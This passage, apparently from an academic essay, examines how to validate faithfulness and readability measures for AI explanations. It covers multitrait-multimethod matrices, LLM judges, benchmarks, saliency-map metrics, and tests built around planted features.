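The objects of measurement were 200 concepts from a middle layer of the small model Pythia-70M, with 100 sampled from each of two extraction techniques. One technique treats every unit of the layer as a concept. The other trains a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the layer's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large set.

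To measure faithfulness, a program alters the layer's numbers and records how the model's output changes. It either nudges the numbers slightly towards the concept or removes the concept. If *h* is the list of numbers and *v* is the concept's direction, removal gives

*h*′ = *h* − (*v*ᵀ*h* / *v*ᵀ*v*) *v*

This is the list closest to *h* in which the concept has no activity. Li and colleagues measured the change in output in four ways: by the model's error, all its predicted probabilities, the score of its predicted word, and the score of the correct word. One of the eight combinations was too slow to compute, which left seven measures.

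Readability is how easily people can understand a concept. Six of the seven readability measures calculate how similar the words that activate the concept most are to each other, or do the same for the words that the concept makes the model favour. For the seventh, GPT-4 describes the concept and then uses the description to guess how active the concept is on each word.

Li and colleagues required a reliability of at least 0.9, a conventional minimum. They calculated each measure twice and also checked its consistency across ten batches of text with Cronbach's alpha, treating the batches as questionnaire items. Four of the 14 measures failed. The GPT-4 score changed too much when recalculated, and one faithfulness measure and two readability measures varied too much between batches.

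Among the remaining measures, the faithfulness measures correlated with one another at about 0.5 on average, and with the readability measures at only 0.0 to 0.3. This looks like convergent and discriminant validity, but the gap may come from the procedures as well as the traits, because every faithfulness measure records a change in output after a disturbance and every remaining readability measure compares words. Since no method measures both traits, Campbell and Fiske's third criterion can't be applied to this pair.

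Procedures clearly had some influence, since two faithfulness measures agreed more closely if they altered the layer in the same way or expressed the change in output in the same way. Scores for the predicted word and the correct word agreed especially well, but a good model usually predicts the correct word, so the two measures are often the same calculation.

An average of 0.5 is also hard to judge without knowing how closely faithfulness measures should agree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight definitions of faithfulness and argues that the term does not fully specify the relation between a model and its explanation. If so, two accurate measures can disagree because they define faithfulness differently.

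### What people rated and what they did not

Three people rated the readability of all 200 concepts from 1 to 5, once for the words that activate a concept and once for the words it makes the model favour. Their ratings agreed well, with Kendall's τ between 0.72 and 0.81 for each pair of raters. Li and colleagues used these ratings to check the computed measures but left them out of the matrix. The following rank correlations are for the computed measures that did best, which compare words by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning):

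| Computed score | People's rating of activating words | People's rating of favoured words |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activating words | **0.70** | 0.24 |
| Similarity of favoured words | 0.23 | **0.80** |

These four values are the part of a small matrix that correlates human ratings with computed scores. The result is encouraging, since each computed score agrees with the rating it should match and hardly at all with the other. The two computed scores correlate below 0.15 with each other. The matrix lacks the correlation between the two human ratings, which would help to reveal a halo effect. The agreement may be somewhat inflated because the ratings and scores were based on much the same word lists.

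Another measure uses the same embeddings of the activating words but calculates the distance between them instead of the angle. It passed the 0.9 threshold but correlated only 0.26 with people's ratings of those words, so passing the threshold isn't enough. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a similar problem in two of 21 language models that grade other models' answers. Both gave almost the same grades when asked again (reliability above 0.95), but the order of the answers strongly influenced their grades.

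People rated only readability, so the study had no human measure of faithfulness and can't show whether people and metrics agree about it. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people can't judge faithfulness, asking participants to rate it would not have helped. A prediction task might have helped. Participants could see a concept's most activating words and predict how the model's output will change when a program removes the concept.

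### Experts and language models as judges of summaries

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, compared human ratings with an automatic measure on the same four traits. They used 1,700 news summaries written by 17 models. Three experts had rated every summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

The first matrix from Xiao and colleagues treats the three experts as three methods. Ratings of the same trait by different experts correlated between 0.68 and 0.81, except for fluency, which had correlations of 0.40, 0.53 and 0.63. They were mainly concerned about coherence and relevance, which correlated 0.65 to 0.71 when the same expert rated both. But fluency looks worse, because one expert's fluency ratings correlated 0.74 with another expert's relevance ratings, which is higher than any correlation between two experts' fluency ratings. Random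 error is unlikely to be the main reason, because each expert's fluency ratings had a reliability of at least 0.95 across articles. The experts seem to have meant different things by fluency.

A second matrix adds G-Eval, which prompts a language model to score a summary on one trait at a time. The block for the experts' combined ratings and G-Eval with GPT-4 is as follows:

| Experts' rating | GPT-4: coherence | GPT-4: consistency | GPT-4: fluency | GPT-4: relevance |
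|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | **0.65** | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | 0.62 | **0.72** | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.75 | 0.47 | **0.60** | 0.71 |
| Relevance | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 | **0.76** |

GPT-4's scores agree well with the experts' ratings on all four traits (the bold values), but its coherence score agrees better with their ratings of fluency and relevance than with their ratings of coherence. Only consistency and relevance meet the second criterion, relevance by just 0.01. Relevance fails the third criterion because GPT-4's own scores for coherence and relevance correlate 0.90. Consistency meets it, but also by 0.01, a margin too small to be meaningful with 17 models.

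The likely cause is a halo effect in the language models' scores. The fifth guideline compares the average correlation between traits within each method. Calculated from the full matrix, this average is 0.52 for the experts, 0.73 for G-Eval with GPT-3.5 and 0.71 for G-Eval with GPT-4.

Xiao and colleagues recommend reviewing the definitions, rating instructions and test set before anyone trains new metrics on the experts' ratings. In the study by Naveed and colleagues, ratings of explanations overlapped even more. They kept their scales separate because earlier research treats the traits as distinct, but advised readers to regard any differences between the scales as provisional.

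### Benchmarks with the same format

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for AI models and a way to score the answers. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose rankings depended on how models formatted their answers, then compared how the other 48 rank the models.

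These benchmarks don't form a crossed matrix, because different teams designed them separately and nobody measured every concept in every format. Desai and colleagues therefore grouped them by concept, such as reasoning or bias, and compared agreement within groups to agreement between groups. Benchmarks in the same group often agree no more closely than benchmarks in different groups. Benchmarks for reasoning and for knowledge agree about as well across the two groups as within them. Within the groups for bias and for refusing harmful requests, many correlations are close to zero or negative. Because a concept such as bias may have several parts that need not correlate, Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

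They also measured the influence of the scoring format. Some benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, some require an exact text match, and some have another language model grade a free answer. In a regression on the correlations between pairs of benchmarks, the coefficient for sharing a format was about twice that for sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). When the regression only separated benchmarks graded by a language model from the rest, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a concept no longer predicted closer agreement.

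The comparison also showed that some benchmarks may not measure what they are meant to. BBQ, for example, was designed to measure social bias. One of its questions describes a man and a woman who both go to the gym and asks who is strong. The text doesn't include the answer, so a model that names the man may be biased or may reason badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

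### Simulated users with three sets of scores

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete crossed design among these studies, but it involves no people. Language models played particular people, and six personality traits were each measured in three ways: a questionnaire, choices between actions in everyday situations, and free written answers that another language model graded.

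One dataset contained 75 well-known characters and public figures. With four language models and five ways of describing each person, it produced 20 matrices. Each matrix allows 18 tests, one for every trait and pair of methods, or 360 in all:

| Criterion | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Same-trait correlation above zero | 99% |
| Higher than correlations sharing neither trait nor method | 79% |
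| Higher than correlations between traits within a method | 71% |
| All three | 68% |

On two datasets of anonymous chat users, 75 and 63 percent of tests met all three criteria. These are good results because, with six traits, each same-trait correlation is compared with ten others in its row and column, and would be the highest only about one time in eleven if the trait made no difference. The failures were concentrated in a few traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination met the third criterion in only 18 percent of its tests on the first dataset.

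However, the same language model supplied all three sets of answers, so part of the agreement may come from its response tendencies. In the first dataset, same-trait scores from different methods correlated 0.73 with each other on average, but less with personality scores voted on by website users (0.62 for the questionnaire, 0.57 for the situations and 0.52 for the free answers). Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell how much of this gap comes from the shared model, because the votes are noisy and cover only broad traits.

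### What carries over to saliency maps

Research on saliency maps has borrowed more of psychologists' tools for reliability than for validity. Tomsett and colleagues argued that a true test of validity would require knowing the correct maps, so they studied reliability instead. Five years later, Fresz and colleagues found little other research that examined the metrics themselves. But the multitrait-multimethod matrix does not require correct maps, so researchers can use it without them.

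The test that Desai and colleagues applied to BBQ would be easy to apply to saliency metrics. A researcher could use scores that toolboxes already compute to check whether a faithfulness metric agrees more closely with other faithfulness metrics or with conciseness metrics. This needs no participants, but it needs many more saliency algorithms than most studies include.

The 0.9 threshold is harder to apply to saliency maps, because whether a metric reaches it depends on how much data each score averages. If a researcher treats the agreement of 0.04 that Tomsett and colleagues found for single-pixel faithfulness as the average correlation between images, the formula for Cronbach's alpha implies that an average over about 216 images would reach 0.9. The metric would then meet the threshold for ranking algorithms but still be useless for judging a single map. Li and colleagues could score the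 same concept on ten batches of text, but a saliency map belongs to one image, so researchers can't check it on others.

Repeating the calculation is uninformative for most metrics. Tomsett and colleagues considered it irrelevant because their algorithms and classifiers give the same result every time. Repetition matters for LIME because its random sampling can produce a different map on each run.

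Collecting the human scores for saliency maps would also take more work. Li and colleagues needed three people to rate 200 concepts, whereas a user performance score for one saliency algorithm usually takes dozens of participants.

The correlations of 0.60 to 0.76 in the summary study are a poor guide to what saliency researchers should expect. GPT-4 and the experts used fairly similar methods, since both read a summary and scored it on the same named traits. Covering pixels and asking people to predict a classifier's output are much less alike. A much lower correlation between a faithfulness metric and a user task could therefore still be reasonably good, provided that the correlations with other traits were even lower.

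The choice of the other traits matters just as much. *PREVis* compares ratings of charts with computed scores, which is close to the design that saliency maps need. It tests discriminant validity against participants' extraversion, and the correlations were close to zero, as expected. This test is easy to pass because extraversion is a property of the person and has no obvious connection to the chart. For a measure of faithfulness, conciseness would be a harder test because conciseness is a property of the map itself.

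## What the correlations can and cannot show when a metric and a user measure disagree

When a faithfulness metric hardly correlates with a user measure, it is tempting to blame whichever of the two one trusted less to begin with. Cronbach and Meehl give three ways to interpret a failed prediction:

1. The test does not measure the construct.
2. The theory behind the prediction is wrong.
3. The study did not test the prediction properly.

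Three things could explain why saliency algorithms with better deletion scores did not help people more in the experiments by Colin and colleagues. Deletion may measure how a classifier responds to strange-looking images rather than how faithful the map is. The theory that faithful maps help people predict a classifier's output may be wrong, because a map shows where the evidence is but not how the classifier used it. And with only six algorithms, the study could have missed a real relationship. The first explanation applies equally to the user task, which is also a test and might not measure what it is meant to.

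Cronbach and Meehl imagine psychologists whose theory of paranoia predicts that certain answers to an inkblot test will be more common among paranoid patients. The psychologists then find no difference. Either the test or the theory could be at fault. The result shows only that the link between the two is undependable, and researchers need firmer evidence about one of them before they can repair it. They should give up the test if plenty of varied evidence already supports the theory, and change the theory if the test has a long record of success. Most cases in psychology fall in between, and Cronbach and Meehl call the choice a gamble on where further effort will be productive.

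Neither the metrics nor the user measures for saliency maps are well established. Faithfulness metrics often rank the same maps differently, and user studies rarely report how reliable their scores are. For practical use, Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test and say that negative evidence should discourage its use until the conflict is resolved. Developers may keep the test and change the theory, but then they have to collect new data. For instance, a researcher who finds a low correlation might decide that the metric measures whether the marked pixels are necessary for the prediction, while the user task measures whether they are sufficient. This could well be right, but the researcher can't confirm it with the same data that suggested it.

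If a fault in the procedure seems likely, they recommend running a better study and reporting nothing in the meantime. This advice is outdated, because researchers who followed it whenever a metric and a user test disagreed would produce a literature in which the two nearly always agree.

### What one low correlation rules out

The correlation of a metric with a user measure is the same number as the correlation of the user measure with the metric, so it cannot point to one of them as the culprit. If faithfulness is the only thing that influences both scores, the correlation is the product of their λ values, as in the reflective model, and λ² is the share of a score's variance that comes from faithfulness. A correlation of 0.20 fits all of these cases:

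| | Metric's variance from faithfulness | User measure's variance from faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Good metric, poor user measure | 64% | 6% |
| Poor metric, good user measure | 6% | 64% |
| Two mediocre measures | 20% | 20% |

The correlation implies that faithfulness accounts for at most 20 percent of the variance in at least one of the two measures. If it accounted for more than that in both, the correlation would be higher.

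But the limit holds only if nothing else influences both scores. Cronbach and Meehl mention an exception in which two tests measure the same construct but hardly correlate, because a second attribute raises one score and lowers the other. The coarseness of a map could have this effect, since people may find smooth blobs easier to read than fine maps, while a metric that works pixel by pixel may give higher scores to fine ones. If faithfulness contributes to both scores with a strength of 0.6, and coarseness contributes 0.6 to the user score and −0.6 to the metric, the correlation is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0, even though faithfulness accounts for 36 percent of the variance in each score.

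A researcher who suspects this can measure coarseness separately and remove its influence from both scores. In this example, the correlation would rise from 0 to 0.56.

### Correcting for random error

Because random error weakens correlations, a researcher can estimate the correlation without it by dividing the observed value by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected *r* = *r* / √(*R*₁*R*₂)

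For example, the observed correlation might be 0.20 and the user measure's reliability 0.50. A plausible reliability for the metric is 0.37, the best agreement between images that Tomsett and colleagues found without the edge detector. The square root of 0.37 × 0.50 is 0.43, so the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.20 divided by 0.43, or about 0.46.

The corrected value depends heavily on the reliabilities, which are often rough estimates. If the user measure's reliability were 0.25, the corrected correlation would be 0.66, but with a reliability of 0.90 it would be 0.35. The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 50 maps, the 95 percent confidence interval for an observed correlation of 0.20 runs from −0.08 to 0.45. The correction widens it to −0.19 to 1.05, a range from slight disagreement to perfect agreement.

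The correction is more useful for comparing cells of the matrix. In the invented example with 100 maps, the computed faithfulness score correlated 0.45 with the faithfulness task and 0.50 with the computed conciseness score, so faithfulness failed Campbell and Fiske's third criterion. If both computed scores have a reliability of 0.90 and the task has one of 0.60, the corrected correlations are 0.61 and 0.56, and faithfulness passes. When user tasks are less reliable than metrics, uncorrected correlations understate the agreement between tasks and metrics more than the agreement among metrics.

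However, the correction removes only the effect of random error. If a metric always gives better scores to photographs whose predictions are fragile, that tendency is systematic and remains in the corrected correlation. The formula also treats both measures alike, so a corrected correlation that is still low is no more evidence against the metric than against the user task.

### Why two metrics can't outvote the users

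An obvious next step is to add another measure and see which side it supports. Suppose metrics A and C correlate 0.6 with each other, and each correlates 0.1 with a user measure U. If the three have one property in common and no other connection, their correlations determine how much of each score comes from that property:

λ_A² = *r*_AC × *r*_AU / *r*_CU = 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 0.6

λ_U² = *r*_AU × *r*_CU / *r*_AC = 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.02

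The value for C is also 0.6. On this interpretation, both metrics measure the property fairly well, and the user measure is almost useless.

However, A and C may also agree because they share a procedure, such as covering pixels with the same grey. If only 10 percent of each measure's variance comes from faithfulness, all three pairs should correlate 0.1. An additional covariance of 0.5 from the shared procedure would raise the correlation between A and C to 0.6 and leave the others unchanged. The user measure is then no worse than the metrics. With a little more shared procedure, it is much better than either of them:

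| | A's and C's variance from faithfulness (each) | U's variance from faithfulness | Part of the 0.6 that comes from the shared procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared procedure | 60% | 2% | 0 |
| Equally good measures | 10% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Better user measure | 2% | 50% | 0.58 |

Every row produces the same three correlations. No test of statistical fit can distinguish between the rows, because the one-factor model has three unknown values and three correlations to fit. It therefore fits perfectly here whether or not it is true.

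Adding more metrics of the same kind makes the mistake more convincing. If a third metric also covers pixels with grey, and correlates 0.6 with A and C and 0.1 with U, the one-factor model explains all six correlations with only four loadings. A shared procedure explains the correlations equally well, even though the result looks like strong support for the metrics. The same would happen in reverse if a researcher added two more questionnaires to U and kept only one metric.

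### A measure that separates the accounts

To distinguish the rows of the table, a researcher needs a measure of faithfulness that shares no procedure with the metrics or with the user measure. If this new measure, V, gets 40 percent of its variance from faithfulness, the three accounts predict clearly different correlations:

| | V with A or C | V with U |
|---|---|---|
| No shared procedure | 0.49 | 0.08 |
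| Equally good measures | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Better user measure | 0.09 | 0.45 |

V doesn't have to be a very good measure, because a weaker V lowers both columns by the same proportion, and their ratio still shows whether A or U depends more on faithfulness. But V can't be too weak in a small study. If faithfulness accounted for only 5 percent of V's variance, the correlations would be 0.17 and 0.03 in the first row, and 0.07 and 0.07 in the second. With 100 maps, the standard error of each correlation is about 0.1, which is too large to tell the two rows apart.

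One candidate for an additional measure is the test that changes the classifier's weights and checks whether the map changes too. It is not ideal, because a map can change for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. A second user task would be riskier because, if the same people did both tasks, the two scores could agree because of the participants' habits, which would make the user measure, U, look better than it is.

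Another approach is to measure the suspected procedure directly. A program can cover random patches of each photograph and record how far the class probability falls on average. This fragility score never uses the saliency map, so it can't measure how faithful the map is. Suppose A and C correlate at 0.6, and a shared reaction to covering accounts for 0.5 of that 0.6. If the fragility score captures that reaction completely, it will correlate 0.71 with each metric, and controlling for it would lower their correlation to 0.2. If the metrics agree because both measure faithfulness well, their correlation should stay near 0.6.

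This check only helps with maps of different photographs, because maps of the same photograph share the same prediction.

### Statistical models of traits and methods

Instead of reasoning about a few measures at a time, researchers can fit a model to the whole matrix. The original model, correlated-trait–correlated-method (CT-CM), describes each score as a sum of three parts:

score = λ × trait + γ × method + error

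Each trait has one factor that influences all its measures, and so does each method. Traits may correlate with each other, and so may methods, but traits and methods are usually assumed to be uncorrelated. With standardised scores, λ² is the share of a measure's variance that comes from the trait, and γ² is the share that comes from the method. A researcher would want to know both shares for a metric and a user task.

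A design with two traits and two methods is too small for this model. The model would have ten unknown values (eight loadings and two correlations between factors), but the matrix has only six correlations from which to estimate them. Three traits and three methods give 36 correlations for 24 unknown values, which should be enough.

Marsh and colleagues call the CT-CM model the conceptual gold standard but not an empirical one, because it fails so often, even on simulated data built to fit it. Sometimes the software fails to converge on a solution. In other cases, it estimates a negative error variance, which is impossible, or a set of correlations between factors that could not all be true at once.

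A simple case shows why more data may not help. Suppose all the trait loadings are equal, and so are all the method loadings. Measures of the same trait by different methods correlate 0.50, measures of different traits by the same method correlate 0.40, and measures that share neither correlate 0.20. The following two solutions both fit perfectly:

| | Unrelated traits | Unrelated methods |
|---|---|---|
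| Variance from the trait | 30% | 50% |
| Variance from the method | 40% | 20% |
| Correlation between traits | 0 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between methods | 0.50 | 0 |

Infinitely many solutions in between also fit equally well. Real loadings are never exactly equal, but if they are similar, very different solutions will fit almost equally well, and the software will have little basis for choosing one.

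Researchers have therefore developed models with stronger assumptions. The correlated-trait–uncorrelated-method model (CT-UM) assumes that the methods are unrelated, as in the right-hand column of the table. This assumption is doubtful for saliency maps because a metric and a user task depend on the same photograph, map and classifier. If the left-hand column were correct, the model would estimate the trait's share of the variance at 50 percent instead of 30 percent.

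The correlated-trait–correlated-uniqueness model (CT-CU) replaces method factors with correlations between the leftover parts of scores that share a method, like the additional 0.5 between metrics A and C. This makes estimation more stable but doesn't separate a method's influence from other leftover variance. In its usual form, the model also assumes that the leftover parts of metric scores and user-task scores are uncorrelated.

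The third alternative, CT-C(M−1), removes one method factor. The analyst must choose a reference method, and the measures that use it define the traits. For the other methods, the model estimates how much of the variance in each measure the reference measures explain and treats the remaining systematic variance as a method effect.

A model that treats one method as the reference is reasonable when that method is already more trusted, as thermometers are over touch. With saliency maps, choosing the reference assumes an answer to the disputed question. Suppose a metric and a user task for faithfulness correlate 0.46 after correction for random error, so that they share about a fifth of their reliable variance. If the metric is the reference, the model attributes about four fifths of the user task's reliable variance to the task's method, and if the user task is the reference, it attributes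 the same share of the metric's reliable variance to the metric's method. The data are identical in both cases, so a researcher who uses this model should at least report it both ways.

According to Marsh and colleagues, experts do not agree on which model is best. They also criticise all four for simply adding the influence of the trait to that of the method. A user task may work well for conciseness and badly for faithfulness, which a general effect of user tasks cannot describe. In their data on eighth-grade students, where school subjects took the place of methods, 28 percent of the variance came from differences between students in the traits and 24 percent from differences in the subjects. Another 15 percent was common to everything, and the largest part, 33 percent, was specific to particular combinations of trait and subject.

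### Keeping the matrix but removing the error

Marsh and colleagues propose avoiding most of these estimation problems by returning to Campbell and Fiske's matrix. They measure each combination of trait and method with several indicators, such as questionnaire items, and estimate a factor for what the indicators have in common. The matrix then contains the correlations between these factors, which are free of the individual indicators' random error. This requires only an ordinary measurement model, which rarely has convergence problems.

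They also turn the guidelines into significance tests. In their data, self-concept in mathematics and self-concept in physics correlated at 0.51. This was 0.16 higher (standard error 0.015) than the correlation between two different traits within mathematics, self-concept and extrinsic motivation, and 0.31 higher (standard error 0.012) than the correlation between self-concept in mathematics and extrinsic motivation in physics.

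The result of the first comparison depends on what counts as a trait. If a researcher treats mathematics as the trait and self-concept as the method, the same two correlations swap roles and the difference becomes −0.16. Measures that meet the third criterion under one choice always fail it under the other. A researcher who groups measures of saliency maps by faithfulness and conciseness may therefore find good discriminant validity where someone interested in "what users need" would find poor validity.

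Such models need a lot of data. Marsh and colleagues recommend more than 200 participants and at least three indicators per factor, and encourage researchers to simulate their own design to find out how many participants they need. Their own study had 18,047 students. Averaged over the whole matrix, the same-trait correlations exceeded those between different traits in the same subject by only 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.005. With 200 students, the standard error would have been roughly ten times larger, too large to distinguish the difference from zero.

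For saliency maps, the 200 participants correspond to 200 objects being measured. No study has tested nearly that many algorithms, but 200 single maps would be manageable if every measure gave a score for each map. Deletion with three fills could provide three indicators of computed faithfulness, and three separate groups of people could provide three indicators for a user task. A design that measured three traits, each with a user task and a user rating, and had 20 people judge each map on each measure would need 24,000 judgments. If each person made 60 judgments in half an hour for £6, as Kares and colleagues paid, this would take 400 people and cost £2,400.

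That is less than the £4,200 needed to add user measures for only twelve algorithms, but the results would apply to single maps and not to the choice between algorithms. Maps of the same photograph or by the same algorithm resemble one another, so 200 maps may amount to considerably fewer independent objects. The only existing comparison that approaches the required size is the one by Nguyen and colleagues, but its metrics cover only one trait and it has too few answers per photograph.

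Better data of this kind would not remove the problem of A, C and U. If all three indicators of computed faithfulness cover pixels, the factor includes whatever they share because of that method, along with any faithfulness. Using a different computed procedure for each indicator would help more than changing the colour that covers the pixels.

### Borsboom's causal objection

Some psychologists think correlations are the wrong starting point for judging validity. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This definition does not include the test's correlations with other measures. They argue that existing theories of validity focus on how researchers gather evidence and what terms mean, when they should focus on what exists and what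 it causes.

Ramminger and Jacobs, in *Primacy of theory*, describe two of the arguments against basing validity on correlations. If validity depended on correlations, two attributes that correlated very highly would have to be the same attribute. A metre stick also could not be a valid measure of rods that are all the same length, because a correlation is undefined without variation, even though the stick measures these rods as well as any others.

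A milder version of the rod problem affects saliency maps. Suppose a metric and a user measure correlate 0.60 across a wide range of algorithms. If a researcher then tests only popular, well-made algorithms whose faithfulness has half the standard deviation, the correlation falls to 0.27, even though the random error in both measures is unchanged. Studies of a few established algorithms may therefore find low correlations partly because the algorithms are similarly faithful.

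A metric and a user measure can also correlate highly for reasons unrelated to the faithfulness of the maps. When the object in a photograph is large and clear, people may predict the classifier's output more easily, and a metric may give better scores because covering the object has a large effect on the output. The two measures would then agree across photographs even if neither responded to differences in faithfulness, in which case neither would be a valid measure of it on the causal definition.

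Defenders of construct validity can reply that correlations are evidence for a causal claim even if they do not define validity. If differences in faithfulness cause differences in two scores, the scores should correlate unless something else cancels the effect. A matrix tests many such predictions at once, including predictions that certain correlations will be low. Besides using correlations, Cronbach and Meehl recommended comparing groups that should differ, changing the conditions of the test, and watching how people arrive at their answers. Watching students take a mathematics test, for instance, can show that they fail because they misread the questions, so their scores do not measure what the tester thought.

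This reply seems right to me as far as evidence is concerned, but it concedes the main point.

The table's rows for A, C and U describe three different causal structures with the same correlations.

The causal definition is also incomplete because it sets no minimum strength for the causal influence. In each of those rows, differences in faithfulness have at least a small effect on all three scores. Under a literal reading, even a user measure with 2 percent of its variance from faithfulness would count as valid. A researcher choosing between a metric and a user task needs to know how much faithfulness affects each score and what else affects it.

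Borsboom and colleagues also require a theory of how the attribute produces the responses. Ramminger and Jacobs illustrate this with a question meant to measure conscientiousness. Conscientious people might read it carefully, notice an ambiguity and answer differently from others. A comparable theory for a user task would be that people notice the marked region, work out what the classifier uses there, and apply this to a new photograph. Such a theory helps to locate a failure, since people who can name the marked region but can't predict the output probably misunderstood the region's role.

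The other condition, that the attribute exists, is harder to meet for faithfulness. Researchers define faithfulness in several ways, and if it is a sum of correctness and completeness, there may be no single attribute that causes the scores. Borgstede and Eggert think the central problem of psychological measurement is that its concepts are poorly defined, not that its attributes are hidden. They would derive measurements from a formal theory, as physicists use Newton's second law to justify measuring mass with a beam scale. Their view fits saliency maps well, since researchers still disagree about what it means for a pixel to matter.

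Borsboom has since moved towards a view of psychological attributes as organising principles, which Ramminger and Jacobs connect with network models. In these models, scores can correlate without a common cause, because the things they measure influence one another. But all three positions that Ramminger and Jacobs compare make measurement depend on a theory of what is being measured. For faithfulness, the causal definition also suggests a more direct test than any correlation, which is to change only how faithful a map is and see which scores change.

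## Tests with known answers that can show which measure failed

To change only how faithful a map is, a researcher must know what the classifier uses. One way to ensure this is to train a classifier that has to rely on a particular mark in the image, then draw the correct map by hand. The researcher then tests the metrics and the users on this map and on deliberately wrong ones. A metric that scores a wrong map above the correct one fails the test, however well it correlates with other measures.

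### How to plant the answer

Suppose a researcher pastes a small square and a small circle into photographs of cats and dogs. Each shape is either blue or orange and can appear anywhere in the picture. The researcher trains a classifier to answer "A" when the square is blue and "B" when it is orange, with the circle and the animal unrelated to the answer. A classifier that ignored the square would be right only half the time. If it is almost always right on new photographs, it must be using the square, so a correct saliency map marks the square. The researcher can quickly check this by recolouring the shapes, since the answer should flip when the square changes colour and stay the same when the circle does.

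Each class needs its own visible mark. If the square appeared only in class A, its absence would be the evidence for class B, and it is unclear what a saliency map should highlight to show an absence.

Three wrong maps are useful as controls. A random map marks arbitrary places, an edge map traces the outlines of everything in the photograph, and a decoy map marks the circle. The decoy map makes the test harder because it looks almost the same as the right map, so a metric that only rewards small, compact maps would score both equally well. The researcher can also train a second classifier that relies on the circle, which makes the circle map right and the square map wrong. If a metric gives the square map the better score for both classifiers, its scores don't reflect what the classifier used.

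In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) show why the decoy matters. They put a translucent watermark on 80 percent of their dog photographs and 20 percent of their cat photographs, then trained classifiers to tell the animals apart. The classifiers clearly used the watermark, because their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where it was equally common on cats and dogs (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Clark and colleagues also trained some classifiers with the watermark on half of each class and others without it.

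Maps from five saliency algorithms gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance of the image, whichever classifier they explained. Whether the test photograph had a watermark accounted for 45 to 67 percent of the variation in that area's importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or merely common during training accounted for 2 to 3 percent. Giving some importance to an uninformative watermark could be correct, because a classifier may have to detect the watermark to discount it. But when Clark and colleagues reversed the numbers that encode light and dark, some algorithms gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, although the pictures looked the same and the classifiers were about as accurate. The experiment did not include Grad-CAM or LIME. A test with one conspicuous mark and no decoy is also too easy, because an edge filter would have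 found the watermark too.

### Reading the four outcomes

In the user test, participants learn that blue stands for A and orange for B, but not which shape the classifier uses. They see a map and a photograph in which the shapes have different colours, and predict the classifier's answer. Without a map, they can only guess. The right map should bring their accuracy close to 100 percent, and the decoy map should bring it close to zero if they believe it.

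| | Users predict better with the right map | Users do not predict better with the right map |
|---|---|---|
| **Metric scores the right map best** | Both measures respond to faithfulness here | The task is at fault, or people cannot read the map |
| **Metric does not score the right map best** | The metric is at fault | Both measures are at fault, or the classifier does not use the square |

If both measures pass these tests, a low correlation between them on ordinary maps needs another explanation, such as unreliable user scores or saliency algorithms that differ little in faithfulness.

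If only the users pass, the metric has failed for this classifier and this fill. Repeating the test with other fills shows whether the fill was responsible. If neither measure passes, the researcher should first recolour the shapes again, because a classifier that doesn't use the square would produce the same result.

If only the metric passes, people may be unable to use saliency maps, or the task may be confusing or too hard even for someone who knows what the classifier does. Researchers can find out which by giving another group the same task with a sentence such as "This classifier looks only at the square" instead of a map.

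- If this group predicts the answers well, the task can detect knowledge of the rule, and the map did not convey it. People may have misunderstood the colours of the heatmap, or its blob may have covered both shapes.
- If this group also guesses, the task is at fault, and its scores are no evidence about the maps.

The sentence should contain the same information as the map. In many forward simulation studies, participants also have to work out how the marked feature affects the output. A sentence that gave the whole rule ("it answers A when the square is blue") would contain more information than any saliency map can show, so people might succeed with the sentence and fail with a perfectly readable map. Such a study needs one group that learns only the location and another that learns the whole rule.

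### The randomisation tests and the reply to them

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known tests with control conditions. These tests destroy what the classifier has learned, rather than planting something for it to learn, and check whether the maps change. One test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. The other trains a new network on images with shuffled labels, which the network can only memorise.

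Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomized, so these algorithms passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same. Their maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. A bird remained visible in their maps after several layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores had changed completely.

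Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images confounded the test. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so the correct map marks the digit, and an untrained network's map might too. Similarity between the two maps therefore does not prove that the algorithm ignores the classifier.

They therefore built tasks in which these two maps should differ. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked both photographs when the network had random weights, but only the espresso when the network had learned the task. Plain gradients did the same, so the test gave no reason to prefer either algorithm.

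The reply relies on visual inspection of example maps, and the network in the espresso task was right only about 77 percent of the time. The reply also doesn't contradict the original observation that guided backpropagation produced nearly constant maps for ordinary photographs. Both results can be true if the algorithm reflects the classifier only when the picture contains more than one candidate. This is a good reason to put both a square and a circle in every photograph, so that there is always more than one candidate.

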